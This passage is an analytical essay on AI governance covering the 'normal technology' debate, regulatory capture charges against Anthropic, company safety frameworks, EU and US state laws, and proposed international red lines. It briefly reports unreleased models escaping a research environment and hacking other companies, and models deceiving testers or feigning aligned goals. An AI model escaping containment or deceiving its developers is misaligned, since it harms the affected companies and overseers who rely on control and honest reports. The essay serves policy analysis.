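Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University develop that doubt most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

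*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the argument as a claim about causes. Many steps separate an increase in AI capability from its effect on society, so institutions have many chances to intervene. Both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Many of the limits on what an AI system can do also lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

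Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can predict the harms well enough to prevent them. Many people had expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened by 2025, while the harm flattering chatbots did to some users surprised most observers. They therefore prefer policies that build resilience, meaning the ability to respond quickly to harms that nobody foresaw.

If sceptics are right, a capability threshold measures an early step towards an attack and gives little information about the later ones. Even if a company proved that its model gives excellent advice on making a pathogen, sceptics could still ask who can use the model, where an attacker would get materials, and how good the defences are. The 2025 laboratory trial, in which AI did not help novices complete the main tasks, gives this objection some support.

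Narayanan (2026) presented the latest version of the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. Narayanan argued that it holds "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. The example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan thought people should take this seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it", and expected no laboratory milestone to put everyone suddenly out of work.

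The best reply to the normal-technology view is that models can do some harm during development. In July 2026, models that OpenAI had not released to anyone broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a model that can reach the internet is effectively deployed, and that better isolation, an external limit of the kind they recommend, would have contained it. But this answer makes safeguards inside the laboratory much more important than the word "deployment" normally suggests.

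People can also disagree about whether Narayanan's condition has been met. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which might be the start of a discontinuity or just faster normal progress. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) helps sort out this disagreement. Williams divides what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into the claims that AI will soon automate its own development, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed. Someone could take METR's finding as good evidence for the direction of the first claim and still think the other two are much too fast.

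### Warnings from companies that sell AI

Sacks's main charge against Anthropic is regulatory capture, meaning that it bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he believed were hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was closely aligned with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

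The economic part of the charge is that safety rules impose fixed costs. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks's objection that large laboratories can absorb these costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 20 percent of the revenue of a startup earning $100 million a year, but about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026.

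Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that month that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training costs fall below a threshold, or cover only the most advanced models. In the example, such an exemption would save the startup the whole $20 million. Kahn, who reported the exchange for *Fortune*, added that food-safety rules probably favour large chains too, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

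The exemptions address much of the charge, but they leave the risk from smaller models in place. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these models, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards. A law that covered them would bring back the burden Sacks complains about.

Even a false suspicion about motives can make a warning nearly useless. Suppose two legislators each think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and its developer then warns that it is. The first thinks the company would give this warning nine times in ten if the model were dangerous and one time in ten if it were harmless, so her estimate should rise to 69 percent. The second agrees about dangerous models but thinks the company profits from fear and would give the warning eight times in ten about a harmless one, so his estimate should rise to only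 22 percent.

A warning is more convincing if giving it hurts the company, because the company then has less reason to give it falsely. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This is some evidence that the warnings can hurt Anthropic's business as well as advertise it, though companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. Amodei has also disclosed that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. The delay probably hurt the company more, but outsiders still have to take its word for the reason.

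A self-interested warning can still be true. American CFC producers accepted international controls partly because they feared facing stricter rules than their foreign rivals, but CFCs were destroying the ozone layer.

People who distrust Anthropic do not all want less regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the industry should not design its own rules. Sacks concludes that the government should do less, but Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

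The widest attack on Anthropic's credibility came on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' more specific charges, which include advertising self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropping unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

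*AISN #86* reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the organisers' director, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything". The signatures therefore show that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but the signatories don't share a view of how dangerous AI is or what anyone should do about it.

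The statement also accuses Anthropic of "quietly" weakening its safety pledges. Anthropic did weaken them, but it announced the change publicly and gave its reasons.

Amodei has answered the underlying criticism more than once. At the share launch, he promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he defended the idea of a race to the top, arguing that rivals copy a careful leader's methods to compete for staff and customers. He has asked recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join, and claims that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He also conceded that staying ahead speeds up the whole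 field.

The recruitment story would be easy to check if Amodei named the companies and the practices. The promise about pressure is harder to check, because outsiders will learn whether Anthropic keeps it only when safety becomes expensive. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that, according to legal experts, the company's structure may not guarantee that it will. An independent trust appoints four of the seven directors, but the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Each co-founder holds shares worth more than $20 billion.

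Other AI companies have this problem too. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that people in Congress and the White House were coming to see AI leaders in general as a political liability. Amodei described the public's hostility to AI as "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and thought the fairest criticism of the industry was that it had not yet delivered the benefits it promised.

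### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

People who distrust a company would normally want to examine the evidence themselves, but the company often holds it. In late November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. VandeHei and Allen note that Amodei confirmed part of this report, including delays to Anthropic's releases. The public learned that some well-informed people were alarmed, but not what they had seen. Readers could therefore interpret the alarm as a sign of extreme danger if they already feared AI, or as a product of the mood inside the companies if they were sceptical.

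Rival companies are in a similar position. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described their competition in November as a "race dynamic in the fog of war". Even if all of them were alarmed, their alarm would not be common knowledge.

Some of the secrecy is hard to object to, because publishing exactly how a model helps with a pathogen could help an attacker. Commercial secrecy, which led Anthropic to remove its forecasts from METR's published study, has a weaker justification.

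Companies can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability in a form that outsiders can assess. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts noted that the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were still worried enough to form an emergency review group. They could judge the mathematics themselves without trusting Anthropic's account of its model. Outsiders can rarely assess evidence about bioweapons this way, because checking it takes a laboratory and publishing it may be dangerous.

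### Rivalry and the meaning of official words

A government can believe that AI is dangerous and still reject safeguards because it is more afraid of falling behind. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) observed in January that advocates of deregulation in the United States tend to justify it as necessary to keep pace with China. In August, Sacks argued that an AI regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers, would create a queue of models awaiting approval. He said it would also handicap the United States against China, which he expected not to adopt the same constraints. This argument does not depend on doubting that the models are dangerous.

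In July, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of one kind of coding, at roughly 40 percent lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). This gave some support to the case against regulation, because an American delay would do more harm and protect the public less with a rival so close. But Moonshot also planned to release the model's weights within days. Someone worried about misuse could take the same news as a reason to seek an agreement with China quickly, before anyone can download the next, more dangerous model.

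Kahn objected that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly. The first point is weaker than it looks, because labelling content burdens a developer much less than waiting for permission to release a model. The second shows that a country can enforce safety rules and still win a long rivalry, though the US government was not relying on private companies to win the Cold War.

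China's official language on AI has recently expressed more alarm. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in AI progress, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

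An official position may reveal little about what a government thinks or intends. Stalin approved international inspection in 1946 while his bomb programme continued at full speed. Taken literally, the essay and Sacks's remarks suggest that Beijing is more worried than Washington, but both could serve other purposes. A Chinese warning might strengthen China's claim to help write international rules, or encourage Americans to slow down while they are ahead. An American official who opposes regulation has a reason to play down the danger whatever he privately thinks.

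Governments' actions are usually better evidence, though they are also ambiguous. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which suggests that it took the model's power seriously. But a government that cared only about staying ahead of other countries might have done the same. An action is good evidence of fear only if rivalry would not also explain it. The White House's agreement with China in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents is harder to explain by rivalry, but a hotline requires so little of either government that they could agree to one without much fear. China would give a clearer signal if it stopped its own companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models, because those companies would lose some of their appeal to foreign customers.

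### Scientific panels

One remedy is to have people with less at stake assess the evidence. World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* for this purpose. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and is ultimately responsible for its text. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who give technical feedback but do not control what the writers publish. The report lists China among these countries, but not the United States.

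One of the report's strengths is the range of views among its contributors. Kapoor helped write the February 2026 edition, and Narayanan was a senior adviser, as were Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are much more worried about losing control of AI. Contributors don't have to endorse every sentence, but a reader who distrusts Anthropic can at least find the evidence in a document that critics of Anthropic's worldview helped write.

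The report can do little about secrecy, because its writers assemble existing research and have no right to demand a company's internal results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part as reviewers. The report also makes no policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for governments to support, but it leaves them to resolve the evidence dilemma themselves.

The report's influence is hard to trace. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, singled out capability thresholds and if-then commitments as practical approaches. This suggests that the report can at least spread a common vocabulary, but the foreword does not commit India to adopting either approach. An annual report can also fall behind the technology, although its team publishes shorter updates between editions.

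The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General recommends its 40 members, and the Assembly appoints them to serve in a personal capacity. Each year the panel must summarize the evidence relevant to policy without prescribing policy. Bengio and colleagues limited their own report to risks from the most advanced models, partly to complement the panel's broader work. Like Bengio's team, the panel cannot make companies share internal records, and its findings can change safeguards only if governments or companies choose to act on them. The General Assembly gives the panel a wider mandate than a summit could, but the United States objected to it, and most of the leading frontier developers are American.

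### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators address secrecy more directly. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, the kind of continuing access an employee has. The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic adopted the idea voluntarily, and embedded evaluators had started work there by the end of November.

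Karpf thinks the comparison with banks fails because bank supervisors are there by law and can call on a regulator with the power to impose large fines, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators. He also sees a problem with pay. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for those jobs, and may be reluctant to offend a future employer. If they earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money is likely to come from funders who are invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

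Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's reasoning about automated research, which partly answers this argument. METR may also have influenced Anthropic, which declared its threshold met days after METR's October study, though the company gave its own expectations as the reason.

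This record gives more reason for confidence in METR's candour than in its power. An evaluator everyone trusted could tell the public that alarming evidence existed even if the evidence had to stay secret. To earn that trust, it would need to be able to publish its overall conclusion without the company's permission and keep its access afterwards.

Amodei's November outline for legislation would require embedded evaluators, which partly answers Karpf's objection. A law could go further by having a public body choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers. This might satisfy people who distrust Anthropic because it is a company, but it would probably do little to reassure Sacks, who also distrusts the regulator.

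## Agreeing on thresholds before they are reached

Governments that disagree about how likely a danger is can still sign the same if-then commitment. Suppose two governments agree that a model able to coach a novice through making a pathogen would cause each of them a loss of 50 without safeguards, and that safeguards would cost each of them 10. The first puts the chance of such a model within two years at 60 percent, and the second at 5 percent. If the safeguards had to start today, their expected benefit would be 30 for the first government but only 2.5 for the second, which would refuse because they cost 10. If the safeguards start only when such a model exists, each government spends 10 to avoid a loss of 50 if the model arrives, and nothing if it doesn't. The first then expects a net gain of 24 and the second a net gain of 2, so both can sign.

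Some governments will still refuse. If testing costs each government 1 whether or not the model ever arrives, a government that puts the chance at 2 percent expects the safeguards to be worth only 0.8 and does not join. A government that expects a loss of only 8 from the unprotected model refuses however likely the model is.

Agreeing early also helps because nobody knows yet who will be ahead. A company that can't tell whether it or a rival will build the first dangerous model may accept a rule that delays whoever does. Once the model exists, its developer knows exactly what it would lose by following the rule, and has a strong reason to avoid complying.

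### The Seoul promises

In May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

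That last promise made no exception for what rivals did, so as written, it was stricter than the policies METR had recommended. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had reached them. Home governments could offer advice, but companies did not need their approval.

About ten of the 16 companies had published a framework by the time of the Paris summit. xAI's was a draft, and the company missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks by early 2026, including some that joined the Seoul commitments late. Most of the frameworks define thresholds by what a model can do. Few state how much risk the company would tolerate, although the Seoul text had asked for this.

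The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union made a parallel promise to work out shared thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight. The United States signed, but China did not.

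The proposals were never delivered. France had widened the Paris agenda to include jobs, energy and public-interest AI, and the new American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. About sixty countries, this time including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that set no thresholds. The United States and Britain declined to sign it.

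At the Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. It set no thresholds either, although India's technology minister had just praised them in the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*. The declaration had roughly three times as many signatories as the one in Seoul, but it left out the plan for shared thresholds.

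### The company frameworks compared

The table sets version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) beside frameworks that three of its rivals published in 2025.

| Framework | Risk areas | Trigger | Response | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | For known weapons, a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training | At least ASL-3 safeguards for weapons; risk reports, plus security and monitoring goals for automated research | None for these plans, but Anthropic won't follow its stricter industry-wide recommendations alone |
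| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | "High" if a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, "Critical" if it could open new ones | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but must announce it |
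| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | A "critical capability level" for each main area | Stronger protection of the weights, and a written safety case before release | Google's adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack | No release of a high-risk model; a halt to development if Meta cannot reduce a critical risk | No separate clause, but the word "uniquely" has a similar effect |

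All four companies cover chemical and biological weapons, which is the closest the industry comes to a shared threshold. But the same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. Anthropic considers how much help a model gives, while Meta considers whether it gives an attacker something that existing tools, including other AI models, do not. Meta's model could therefore stay below Meta's threshold if a rival had already released an equally helpful one.

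The frameworks also differ in what they measure. In August 2025 xAI set a limit that its models should answer fewer than one in 20 of the requests they are supposed to refuse. This is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how much harm an answer could do.

A list of thresholds drawn up in advance can omit the first serious danger to appear. Anthropic's older policy kept cyber operations under assessment but set no formal threshold for them, and Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 version dropped the references to cyber operations. By June, Amodei was citing Claude Mythos Preview as the leading example of how powerful and risky AI had become, mainly because such models threatened computer security. Anthropic could still protect the model, but it had no published cyber threshold that other companies or governments had already accepted.

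Escape clauses make sense for each company, but together they can weaken safeguards across all of them. If several companies may each relax their safeguards when a rival releases a model without them, one careless release allows all of them to do so. If the clauses also cover models that are still in development, no release is needed. Two careful companies training in secret could each suspect the other of neglecting safeguards, and both could invoke their clauses in good faith.

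### What the law makes binding

Laws now draw on company frameworks, much as Anthropic and METR hoped. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, a developer must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer must also define tiers of risk, based partly on what its models can do, decide which tiers are acceptable, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

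Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but developers must meet the duties in the Act whether or not they sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the three sets of rules, Europe's comes closest to an if-then commitment because it requires developers to hold back. The developer still sets the threshold, although the Commission can challenge it.

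California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Their frameworks must explain how they use thresholds to identify models that could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require a pause when a model crosses one. A company may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

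A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In August 2026, Anthropic was taking in that much revenue about every eight minutes. The bad publicity would probably matter more. Both are less of a threat to a company if its promises are vague.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law, though its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents is shorter than California's.

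These laws require companies to have capability thresholds, but none of them sets a common one. The figures they set for computing power and revenue determine which companies have to write frameworks.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception so much that ordinary competition could trigger it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

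The new clause was in a footnote, while the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic listed what it would do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thought the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping at least the ASL-3 safeguards for weapons risks. The second includes protecting weights against theft by most states (RAND's SL4) once models cross the more serious thresholds. Anthropic had previously treated some of the second list as its own obligations. It now promises to work towards these measures and argue for them, but doesn't promise to adopt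 them alone. It also no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's old and new policies both take account of what competitors do. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and adds stricter ones if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters a great deal when nobody can see what competitors are doing, because a company will then usually keep the safeguards it started with.

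Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the rewrite, defended it on several grounds. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or accepting something almost as burdensome. He expected a company that paused alone to look alarmist, while rivals close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. He also thought a company near the lead would be more convincing in calling for everyone to slow down.

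His other reasons came from running the old policy. The ASL-3 rules had set a difficult but achievable goal, and Karnofsky thought they had pushed many teams into building filters that were hard to evade. The higher goals seemed out of reach, which gave staff a reason to argue that models hadn't crossed the thresholds. He also came to think it had been a mistake to imagine that a single threshold could come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. That idea was an important part of the original theory, which he had helped to create.

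Williams and Freund, who assessed the rewrite for GovAI, an AI governance research institute, disliked it at first but came to view it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options if it could not meet its own standards: pause and fall behind, invoke the escape clause and be tempted to play down the risk it was adding, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally, and a promise to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

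Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable warning because Anthropic would have had to give something up to pause. A report in which the company admits to a high risk and then justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the extra reporting. They argued that if the real problem was collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

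Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December, and it keeps the split. A revision in April had made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The policy replaces the escape clause with a duty to give reasons. If Anthropic decides that the industry-wide risk from AI is high and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the independent trust must both approve the decision.

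Anthropic had an early chance to apply the new rules in November, when it declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. At that point the rules set goals instead of requiring a pause. One goal is an "eyes on everything" system, which logs all critical AI development and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Zinner found no announcement of the crossing apart from the share filing, in which Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". Companies will have to announce crossings much more prominently if thresholds are to prompt other companies to act.

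Anthropic slowed down that autumn, though no rule required it to. It delayed its next model by six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve its alignment work, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into stronger ones. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

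This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act carefully without a rigid commitment. But a pause is less useful for coordination if the company has not promised it in advance. Rivals could not have planned around this delay, because they could not have known that it was coming or what would end it. Amodei wrote in the same month that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, a condition only Anthropic can judge.

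### Triggers that governments could share

Anthropic has also argued for a joint pause. In June 2026, it said that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories to agree on what would trigger it, what would lift it and who would oversee it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Others have proposed similar triggers for governments.

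The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed red lines for AI. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers about whether it can do any of these things. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, the scientists asked governments to prepare for emergencies and agree on verifiable red lines.

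The agreement between Chinese and Western experts on such a list is valuable, but parts of the list are already hard to apply. According to The Next Web, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. If human researchers still approve the work, this does not cross the threshold of AI improving itself without approval. But as the AI does more and approval becomes more routine, it will be harder to tell whether the threshold has been crossed.

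The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it at the launch, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The organisers suggested red lines but left the choice to governments, which made the call easier to sign but postponed the hardest part, agreeing on the lines. By early December 2026 governments had not reached an agreement.

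The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed in late 2024, is closer to an if-then commitment. Countries would let companies keep developing AI but would closely oversee the largest training runs. Government AI safety institutes would examine the models, and if they found that humans were close to losing control, member countries would have to halt the dangerous training.

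This deals with disagreement about the evidence by deciding in advance whose judgement counts. A government that doubts the danger can sign because it expects the institutes never to find it. But the arrangement gives governments a strong reason to seek control of the institutes. A country that had to halt whenever a rival's institute reported danger would fear a false alarm, while a country bound only by its own institute could keep it from reporting any. A joint panel would need a rule for split decisions. Governments accepted such a rule in the Montreal Protocol, which let a large majority tighten the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals for every member, but they had less at stake in refrigerants and spray cans. An AI treaty would also need some way to verify that a halt had happened.

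### Did conditional promises postpone action?

Some people who work on AI safety think the conditional approach wasted several years. They argue that in 2023 the field could have told governments that AI was already advancing too fast and asked for direct limits, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Instead, much of the field's talent and money went into evaluations to test whether models had reached a threshold, and into company policies setting out what to do if they had. Meanwhile, companies could carry on and point out that no model had met the conditions.

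A cautious person writing an if-then commitment in 2020 might well have included among its triggers a model that deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Researchers have since seen models do both in tests, and development has continued. On this argument, companies should act as though they had signed that commitment and pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards.

The experiment is useful because it prompts readers to consider what people would have found alarming before they got used to it. But some of that alarm would have been misplaced. Deception in an artificial test is a warning sign, though it may be weak evidence of how much harm a model could do in practice. Anthropic also later decided that its 2023 threshold for autonomy had been a poor guide to danger. In addition, it is easy in hindsight to pick triggers that models have since met. The main difficulty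 is that someone has to decide which of the old alarms were false, and so far the companies that would have had to stop have usually made that decision.

Karnofsky agreed that there had been less political will for slowing AI than he had hoped, but replied that this counted even more heavily against the case for an immediate pause, since he had seen almost no support for capping the size of training runs. The record mostly supports him. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems and gathered tens of thousands of signatures, but no major developer paused. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, although it relied largely on safety plans that the companies would write themselves. The compute thresholds that later became law trigger duties to assess and report, but don't limit the size of training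 runs.

Amodei similarly wrote in June 2026 that the modest measures Anthropic and others had supported, such as transparency laws, "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible."

However, what is possible depends partly on what leading developers ask for. Legislators who heard in 2023 that companies had a plan for dangerous models had less reason to write their own. Critics wanted Anthropic to say plainly that a pause was possible and desirable, and to help build support for it. In November 2026, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while asking for a slower pace. Nobody can show how much support a different message would have won. Some of the critics also concede that a short pause in 2023 would have achieved little. They wanted it mainly as a precedent that would make later pauses easier, so the disagreement is largely about how valuable that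 precedent would have been.

There is better evidence for the charge that companies rewrite promises when those promises begin to constrain them. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic also dropped the lower threshold for automated research in February 2026, which fits the same pattern. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a main risk category in April 2025, in the same revision that added its escape clause. A critic quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* had complained that the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy was "almost maximally flexible", with hardly any tests, safeguards or responses fixed in advance.

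Karnofsky answers that the first version of a new kind of policy is bound to contain mistakes, and that he had always expected major changes. Some of the revisions do look like corrections. But outsiders can have trouble telling a correction from an excuse, especially when the company makes the change shortly before the old rule would have constrained it. Under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the trust.

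Companies could make their promises harder to abandon while still allowing changes. They might agree that a weaker rule applies only to models they have not yet started training, or that it needs the consent of an outside body. Either condition would let a company fix a bad threshold, but not in time to release the model that had just crossed it.

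## From alarm to commitments by companies and their home government

American AI companies and the US government made several new commitments in 2026, mostly in response to events that the companies had not anticipated in their frameworks. In spring, a model proved able to break into a wide range of software. In summer, AI agents left a test environment and attacked other companies. In autumn, unreleased models found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects internet traffic. Each time, the danger was easier to see than in any biology test, so these are the best cases so far for judging whether obvious danger leads to joint action.

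### Models that could break into software

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic had shown that the model could find and exploit security flaws in a very wide range of software without human help. The company gave access to a limited group of organisations, mainly large technology companies and the maintainers of widely used programs, so they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

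These organisations could check the danger themselves instead of relying on Anthropic's account. The owner of a program can run the attack, watch it succeed and then fix the flaw, which is a more direct check than any bioweapons test offers.

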